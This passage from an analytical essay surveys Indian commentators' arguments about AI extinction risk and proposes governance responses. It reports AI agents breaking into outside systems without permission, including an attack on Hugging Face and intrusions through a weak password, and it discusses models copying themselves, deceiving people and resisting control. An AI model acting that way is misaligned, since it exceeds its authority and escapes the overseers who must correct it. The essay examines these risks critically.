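Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of the IT company HCL, reached the same conclusion as Bordoloi from the opposite premise. He told the India Today television anchor Rajdeep Sardesai in September 2026 that AI was "running ahead of its delivery" and would not surpass people in a way that made them subordinate, according to Business Today's *'Sher aaya, sher aaya'*. The Hindi phrase means "the lion has come" and is from the Indian version of the story of the boy who cried wolf. Nayar said that the lion never arrived, but in the usual telling it does, after the villagers have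 heard so many false alarms that they ignore the boy.

Nayar ran a large technology company, so his experience of products that fall short of their sales pitch deserves some weight. It is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities to arrive later than the laboratories predict, but it does not show that they will never arrive. It also fits poorly with the fact that OpenAI's agents had solved the mathematical problem that month.

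### Sikka in February and September

Vishal Sikka, the founder of Vianai and a former chief executive of Infosys, has sounded both more alarmed and more dismissive than Ravindran. At the Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, speaking straight after Demis Hassabis, he called AI safety "an existential issue" and said that people can make swarms of agents do "completely reckless things". He added that "we don't yet have ways to understand or deal with this" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-Vishal Sikka*, 2026).

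Sikka said that engineers had made nuclear power safe over more than 80 years and must do the same with AI. He meant the analogy to encourage the audience, but nuclear safety frameworks developed over decades, as Deccan Herald (2026) noted. If Sam Altman's forecast of early superintelligence within a couple of years is even roughly right, engineers will have to learn much faster than they did with reactors.

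By September, after the laboratory chiefs had called for slower development, Sikka was saying it was nonsense that AI would end humanity. According to Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026), he considered the talk of doom overblown and said of the people in elite laboratories who warn of it, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is". He blamed the year's incidents on poor instructions and training data, and said that powerful tools do damage in untrained hands.

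An interview he gave in February, in the week of the summit, makes the two positions easier to reconcile. He thought that the machines had no purposes of their own but that careless people could cause a disaster with them. In NDTV's *Best Way To Predict Future Is To Invent It*, he says that language models do not understand questions and only generate the next most likely word. Tested in the right way, they will act as if they were protecting themselves, but "they are merely imitating patterns observed in training data". He also warns that giving agents control of computer or messaging systems "at hyper speed and scale" could be catastrophic.

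His account of the cause has thus stayed much the same, and by "existential" he may have meant only that the problem was grave. But his two statements still conflict over how much anybody knows. Someone who believes that there is no way yet to understand or deal with swarms of agents cannot be very sure about the limits of the damage they might do. Between the two statements, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which bore out his February warning and gave him no new reason for confidence. He could reasonably have called extinction unlikely in September, but "nonsense" was too strong.

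### Does it matter whether the machine means it?

Sikka's point about imitation is common in India. Bordoloi returned to the subject in March 2025, after a viral demonstration of AI communication set off talk of an apocalypse. In *Anthropomorphisation of AI* (2025), Bordoloi compared "AI phobia" to the medieval plague and traced it to the habit of treating machines as people. In the American debate, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not mean that AI's effects will be small.

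The case for worry does not depend on AI having feelings, though these writers are right that a chatbot's talk of wanting to live is poor evidence that it wants anything. An Indian columnist wrote in Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* that the danger "needs no robot with red eyes", only a patient system whose goal differs slightly from ours, and imagined such a system running a power grid, a bank or a laboratory that designs diseases. If an agent copies itself to another computer, engineers have to find the copy, even if the agent did so because its training data contained stories about machines that copy themselves.

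If a model learned self-protection by imitating its data, engineers might be able to train it out, but a drive that arises in any capable system pursuing a goal would be much harder to remove. Geoffrey Hinton expects the second kind of drive. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports his warning that AI could work out intermediate goals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody gave it a bad purpose. Sikka's remarks to NDTV do not address this possibility.

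His explanation of the incidents also comes close to the problem that alarms the laboratories. An agent that enters somebody else's computer system because of a badly worded instruction is doing what the instruction implies rather than what people intended. Better instructions would help with simple tasks, but they are a less convincing remedy for an agent that works on its own for days, because nobody can list in advance everything it should not do.

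Sikka's own example suggests how much such an agent could do. He told the summit that a friend had used an AI coding tool to rebuild a public service alone in 14 days, after 15 engineers had taken nine months to build the original. He estimated the productivity gain at more than 250 times. A system that powerful could do a lot of damage if given a mistaken instruction, even if it has no understanding of language.

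### An engineering problem

Andrew Ng, the American co-founder of the online education company Coursera, raised a related objection at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi in October 2026. He said the Hugging Face attack had revealed "engineering problems to be solved". Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, he said, but engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also thought that blaming AI for an attack made no more sense than blaming a hammer for a dent in the wall, and warned that companies would be tempted to use a "rogue AI" as an excuse.

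Ng is right that any company that releases an agent should answer for what the agent does. An Indian victim would gain nothing from a debate about whether the software had intentions. But holding the company liable does not make the agent controllable, and unlike a hammer, an agent can choose what it acts on.

The comparison with flying is more useful, though it supports caution more than Ng suggested. Engineers learn from crashes because the rest of the world survives them. Sikka's nuclear example has the same limit. Aviation authorities also ground aircraft whose faults they do not understand. In 2019, after two crashes, they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide for more than a year. Anyone who wants to treat AI like aviation should therefore be open to pausing a system that keeps failing.

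Vembu told the Press Trust of India that he was "absolutely not" worried about AI wiping out humanity, but he does expect more dangerous cyberattacks. According to webindia123's *Cheaper cost for superintelligence could empower cyber attackers, but also strengthen defence* (2026), he said on 8 October that falling costs would let more people launch sophisticated attacks, while India could use the same technology to find weaknesses sooner. Ravindran called this an arms race and thought the advantage would depend partly on resources and expertise. Both men assume that defenders can keep up. This is plausible for software, which a company can repair in hours, but much less plausible for a new pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

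Vembu's larger fear is that people will lose their judgement and skills as they depend more on AI, Business Standard reported in September. Prathosh AP of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru raised a similar worry in a classroom talk that went viral. *‘A civilisational crisis’* (Aravind, 2026), an interview for Newslaundry, discusses Prathosh's question of what "moat" humans have left when AI can do the work. He was asking what purpose people would have, not whether they would survive, although the title could be read as a warning of extinction.

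### The objections after the incidents of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence against any claim that a person always stands between an AI agent and the outside world. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September, so the problem was not limited to one careless company. People had made decisions beforehand, as Ravindran said, including bad ones about how to set up the tests, but nobody approved the intrusions.

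The incidents also weaken the argument that people could simply switch off a dangerous system. The Hindustan Times columnist pointed out that Anthropic discovered its models' three intrusions only when it went back through its test records. People will not switch a system off if they do not know that they need to. However, the companies did stop some of their systems once they understood what had happened, and there are no reports that the agents could have prevented this. Ravindran's argument therefore still holds for current systems that people are watching closely.

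None of this shows that extinction is likely. The columnist wrote that Anthropic's models got in through a weak password and treated a real company as part of a game, which is alarming but a long way from a plan to harm humanity. To kill everyone, an AI system would need a goal that led it to do so, the ability to go unnoticed or resist being stopped, and physical means that worked on every continent. The agents of 2026 crossed a digital boundary without permission, but they did not show that they could keep what they had taken while people tried to remove them, or build anything in the physical world.

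Ravindran's demand for a pathway is reasonable, and the most worrying answers involve biology. According to the Hindustan Times column, Anthropic's September report on misuse described a user who asked Claude for help in making the chikungunya virus more harmful. A long chain of human decisions protects people only if someone in it wants to stop. In this case a person supplied the intention and would have done the laboratory work, and every decision was malicious.

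## Who in India takes catastrophic risk seriously, and what do they propose?

Ravindran asked people who fear extinction to explain how it would happen, but the Indians who share that fear have mostly asked what a country should do when it cannot rule out the worst outcome. The most prominent are an economist in government, a former defence secretary, a retired army colonel and two writers for a news site. They worry for different reasons, and their proposals range from testing models in India to creating a new international body.

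### Why they worry

V. Anantha Nageswaran became less confident that humanity would survive AI while he was the government's chief economic adviser. In May 2023 he and Aparajita Tripathi wrote that human beings were survivors and would probably outlive any AI doomsday. They worried more about human creativity, decisions made without a human conscience, and what people would do with the time AI saved them. In August they wrote in Mint that the film *Oppenheimer* had brought the thought of extinction back. Its director, Christopher Nolan, had told the Financial Times that AI experts felt they were living through their own Oppenheimer moment.

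A film about the 1940s is not evidence about AI, but their argument does not depend on it. They took a principle from risk management, that a manager has to take even a very unlikely catastrophe seriously because the loss would be so large. If $p$ is the probability of the event and $L$ the number of lives lost, then

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times L$$

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone over the next ten years. India has about 1.45 billion people, so its expected loss would be 1.45 million lives. Road accidents in India kill about 170,000 people a year, or 1.7 million in a decade. Even an optimist who puts the risk that low would have to rank it close to road accidents by expected deaths.

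Nobody knows $p$. At one in a million, the expected loss falls to 1,450 lives, and "exceptionally low" could describe either that probability or one in a thousand. The expected loss also measures the size of the danger, not the value of reducing it. If an Indian policy removed a thousandth of a one-in-a-thousand risk, it would save 1,450 Indian lives in expectation, and a vaccination campaign might save more for the same money. So the argument depends on India being able to affect the outcome, which the electronics ministry denied in September 2026.

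Samrat X and Sharma's Newslaundry essay started from the dispute over motives and sorted opinion into people who agree that AI may kill everyone, people who think AI executives are trying to fool everyone, and people who can't say. They proposed a fourth camp for those who hold both of the first two views, because "the two are not mutually exclusive."

They had conceded that the chiefs might be lying, so they needed other sources. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

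The two writers then overstate how much experts agree. They describe a broad consensus among leading academics and industry figures that superintelligent systems may emerge, escape human control and turn against people. But the industry leaders they name, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, run the companies that the writers suspect of fooling the public. Without those four, the consensus is Hinton, Coxon and whichever other academics agree with them, and a reader could cite Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng against it.

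People in the fourth camp fear AI and distrust the companies that sell it, so they can't rely on those companies' promises about safety. They ought to want inspectors whom the companies neither choose nor pay, which is more than Amodei and Altman have offered.

Ajay Kumar published "Ahimsa against extinction" in Business Standard on the eve of Gandhi's birthday, which is also the International Day of Non-Violence. He wrote that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity, and warned that it might come within this decade. He expects AI to start improving itself faster than researchers can understand or control it, with each improvement speeding up the next while the people checking the systems work at the same pace as before. He also thinks neither the United States nor China will slow down alone, for fear that the other would pull ahead.

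This closely resembles the argument the Center for AI Safety made in 2023, and few Indians as senior as Kumar have made it in print. He relies mostly on Coxon's warning. The break-ins of that summer would have been stronger evidence, because they showed that the capabilities of existing systems were already outpacing oversight.

Vivek Chadha, a retired army colonel, works at the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a Delhi think tank funded by the defence ministry. On the last day of the Delhi summit, his *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra* (Chadha, 2026) compared artificial general intelligence to the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics. In the Mahabharata, the teacher Drona passes the secret of the Brahmastra to his son Ashwatthama, who is unfit to have it. Ashwatthama fires it in anger, and the hero Arjuna fires his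 own in reply. Arjuna sees what will follow and calls his back, but Ashwatthama does not know how.

Chadha quotes the extinction statement in full and thinks the world is in the period just before the weapon is fired. He expects a general AI to teach itself, and fears people would lose control over where its learning led. He thinks it might protect itself, copy itself and deceive people, and that even a slight possibility of it coming to see human beings as "the 'other'" could end in catastrophe.

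The epic fits only part of this fear. Drona's mistake was to trust the wrong person, so Chadha asks how to keep the weapon away from the next Ashwatthama. But if the AI makes its own decisions, it matters much less whether Arjuna or Ashwatthama switched it on. Ashwatthama's failure to recall the weapon is the better parallel, because loss of control means no one can call the AI back. It is also somewhat awkward for an Indian defence analyst to argue that only the worthy should hold a powerful technology, since the nuclear powers have argued much the same and India has spent half a century disagreeing with them.

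### Testing models in India

Kumar has the most detailed proposals. He begins with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A program that screens job applicants must meet strict requirements, while a customer-service chatbot has to meet few. But a chatbot may become more capable once it is in service. In Kumar's example, it becomes able to spot errors in the organisation and starts correcting them by itself, although the company still classes it as customer service.

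Kumar wants India to regulate AI by capability as well as by use. Officials would define thresholds, and a system that crossed one would need more testing and closer oversight before anyone could deploy it. He draws on the safety requirements for nuclear material and the biosafety levels for pathogens, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds, whereas under Kumar's plan the government would set them.

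The EU's AI Act already does some of this. Kumar acknowledges that it requires extra safeguards for general-purpose models that present systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train a model. But computing power is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities, and a company can connect a finished model to new tools without retraining it. Kumar therefore has a good case for continuous testing.

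To do the testing, he wants the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, to invest in work such as adversarial testing, in which engineers try to make a model misbehave, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He would also enlist start-ups. After its budget cut, the programme may not have enough money for all this.

Testing also depends on access to frontier models, which Indian engineers get only if the maker allows it. The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington can overrule the maker, so Amodei's offer to test models with India may not be enough. India could make access a condition of selling in the country, and companies would then have to weigh granting it against losing Indian customers.

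Even with full access, Indian tests would come late in the process. They could keep a dangerous model out of Indian banks and hospitals, but they could not prevent an accident inside an American laboratory. A system that escaped from one could reach Indian computers without anyone in India having bought it. Kumar's thresholds are much better suited to the corrective chatbot than to the extinction he describes at the start of his column.

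Kumar adds that officials should hold delegated authority so that they can act on a new risk without waiting for a new law. Drug regulators can already authorise a medicine in an emergency, and aviation regulators can order changes to an aircraft as soon as they learn of a fault. Such speed is sensible if AI develops as fast as he expects, but an official who can suspend an AI service overnight could also suspend a chatbot that had embarrassed a minister. The Telegraph's editors, who worried in 2023 about how rarely the Indian press holds the powerful to account, would probably ask who could overrule the official.

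### A coalition outside Washington and Beijing

Kumar and Chadha both want India to lead an international effort, citing its influence in the Global South and its population, the world's largest. Chadha also argues that India has no part in the rivalry between the great powers, while Kumar points out that it contributes nearly 17 per cent of global economic growth. Kumar wants the countries that will bear the consequences of superintelligence to have a voice. They would share information, work on ways to verify what developers do, agree on common safeguards, and press the United States and China towards principles everyone could accept.

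Chadha proposes an AI task force modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes guidelines against money laundering and terrorist financing, then sends evaluators to see how well each country follows them. He thinks AI is too decentralised for a single regulator, and his task force would have regional bodies attached, as the FATF does. It would also collect the warnings that experts now issue individually.

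Kumar and Chadha disagree about how concentrated frontier AI is. Kumar says only a handful of laboratories build it, and he is right about the most dangerous systems. This changes what Chadha's task force would do. Financial evaluators have work in every country because money passes through thousands of banks, but an AI task force looking for loss of control would mostly need to visit two countries.

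Those two are the hardest to pressure. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them, which gives listed governments a strong reason to improve. The system works because the largest financial powers, including the United States, support it. A coalition led by India could publish a list with the United States at the top, but it is hard to see which banks or AI buyers would then stay away. The coalition's strongest source of pressure would be access to customers in its member countries, if those countries acted together. A single country that blocks ChatGPT mostly hurts its own users, but thirty countries blocking it together might get a response.

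India's diplomacy has been moving in another direction. On the day Chadha's brief came out, India and the United States signed a joint declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). A government can sign that and still work for safeguards, but the declaration makes India look less neutral than Chadha supposed.

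Indian diplomats at the United Nations have cautiously supported discussion of AI risks. At the Security Council, George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, stressed AI's tremendous potential for growth and recalled Modi's call for governance that would "address risks, and build trust". In June 2026, India's ambassador met the leaders of the UN's scientific panel on AI, including Yoshua Bengio. At that meeting, Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, welcomed the panel's efforts but wanted its work "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States". India seems wary of the panel becoming more ambitious than member states intended.

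Parvathaneni also aligned India with a statement by "the G77 and China", the large group of developing countries in which India usually negotiates. India's usual allies therefore speak jointly with one of the two powers that Kumar wants to balance, so a coalition outside both would need different members. Such a coalition had begun to form a week before his column, when twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control. India did not join them, which is the clearest sign of how far the government was from Kumar's position, although he may have been writing partly to change that.

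### A halt

Neither Kumar nor Chadha calls for a halt to AI development. Kumar thinks AI's advance is unlikely to stop, and Chadha calls the arrival of general AI inevitable. The demand for a halt comes from abroad, in the statement that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, who later brought his warning to Delhi, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers say it might cause extinction.

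The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures. Its announcement names about two dozen well-known supporters, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, a retired American admiral, a papal adviser and a former president of Ireland. None of them works in India. With so many signatures, the full list very probably includes Indians, as both 2023 lists did, but the institute did not put forward an Indian name to persuade Indians.

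The condition about public support also raises the question of whether the public includes Indians. In a poll of Americans that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Nobody has asked Indians the same question, and a quarter of the Indians Pew interviewed in 2025 had no answer to a simpler one about AI. The condition cannot be met without Indians if "public" means the people of the world, but if it means only Americans, the institute's supporters have left India out much as the laboratories have.

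A ban on AI that nobody has yet built would suit India better than many Indian commentators assume. It would treat all countries alike because none would already have the banned technology to keep. That makes it closer to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which India has joined and which forbids the same weapons to every member, than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that these commentators fear repeating. American companies would still have the best permitted models, but India would give up very little by supporting the ban because it trains nothing near the frontier.

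The same convention shows the main objection, which is that a ban is hard to verify. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. A ban on superintelligence would need better checks, probably by monitoring large data centres, and the American government has refused to consider it. Mithun MK, the Pioneer columnist who favours a pause, wanted India to bargain for access to AI in return for restraint. India would have a stronger bargaining position if it had advanced AI development of its own to restrain.

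The measures Kumar suggests still don't match the danger he describes. If humanity might die out within this decade, an Indian testing programme that takes three or four years to build is a small response. He might reply that India should do what it can. But India could also publicly support a prohibition, which would take almost no resources and could start tomorrow. He passes over this option because he doesn't expect AI development to stop.

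### Replies and influence

Mint, which had published Nageswaran and Tripathi, also published one of the sharpest dismissals of fears like theirs. In *AI won't render us obsolete*, the novelist and columnist Manu Joseph writes that he isn't scared, partly because he distrusts any idea that spreads fast. He thinks delusions travel faster than truth. He also traces end-of-the-world fears to Western billionaires, who he says have no predators and so invent some. They seem more paranoid about the apocalypse, he writes, than slum-dwellers in Mumbai.

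Joseph challenges readers to name an old truth that spread quickly. X-rays are an example, since Wilhelm Röntgen announced them in the last days of 1895 and doctors in several countries were using them within a few months. The fear of AI spread slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about it for two decades before most newspapers noticed, so by Joseph's own test it deserves some credit. His remark about billionaires is funny and may be true of some of them, but Nageswaran, Kumar and Chadha spent their careers in economics, the civil service and the army. People in a Mumbai slum have more immediate dangers to think about, so we can infer little about AI from their silence on it.

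Of the Indians who take the danger seriously, Nageswaran held the post closest to power, but he wrote as a newspaper essayist. Four months before his essay, the government had told Parliament that it planned no restrictions on AI. India signed the Bletchley declaration three months after the essay, but nearly every invited government signed it, so it is hard to credit him with India's signature.

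Rai's *From Digital India to AI Nation* credits Kumar with a pivotal role in building Aadhaar and UPI. Nandan Nilekani drew the opposite lesson from those systems about what India should do with AI. Kumar was a senior official in the electronics ministry before he became defence secretary. He now chairs the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits India's senior civil servants and has no say over AI policy.

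Extinction is also a small part of what he writes about AI. In his book, *AI Nation: Bharat's Path to AI Power*, he presents AI as a force that will transform government, education and growth. Discussing it in The Secretariat's *Are We Shaping AI Or Letting It Shape Us?*, he said that "India's AI moment is already here" and would depend on choices about data, talent, institutions and trust. Business Standard's author page, *Ajay Kumar*, lists twenty of his columns between April 2025 and November 2026, on subjects from undersea cables to arms exports, and only one has superintelligence in its headline or summary. The next column, five weeks later, was about the investment India needs to lead in AI. He can consistently support both limits and investment, since his thresholds would bind only the most capable systems, but an official who read him regularly would still think mainly about investment.

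His present job may give him quieter influence. According to The Week's *Future of exams will emphasise skills that AI cannot easily replicate* (2026), he wants the commission's examinations to reward critical thinking and problem-solving over memory. Coaching sites turned the 2023 warnings into study notes for these exams. An exam question about loss of control would reach far more future officials than his paywalled October column.

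Chadha's institute prints a notice in its publications that the views are the author's and not the government's. The officials who would have to propose his task force and Kumar's coalition abroad have been arguing for something else. On the day Newslaundry published its essay, ministry sources said they saw "no reason" to pause Indian research. Their stricter rules on reporting incidents overlap with what Kumar wants, but the sources were concerned about cybersecurity.

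AI safety does get some official attention. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, held a closed meeting on "Science, Safety and Society" in New Delhi before the summit, together with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. The electronics ministry recognised it as an official preparatory event, and Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, attended. His attendance suggests that someone like Chadha could get officials to listen, though it doesn't commit Sood to a view about extinction.

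The question of extinction risk is most likely to receive a scientific answer from Bengio's panel at the United Nations. India's best-placed voice there is Balaraman Ravindran, whose appointment IIT Madras (2026) announced in February. He shares the minority's unease about reckless deployment and the race to superintelligence, and would be a useful ally for Kumar on testing. But he doubts that AI will cause extinction, because nobody has yet shown him how it would happen.
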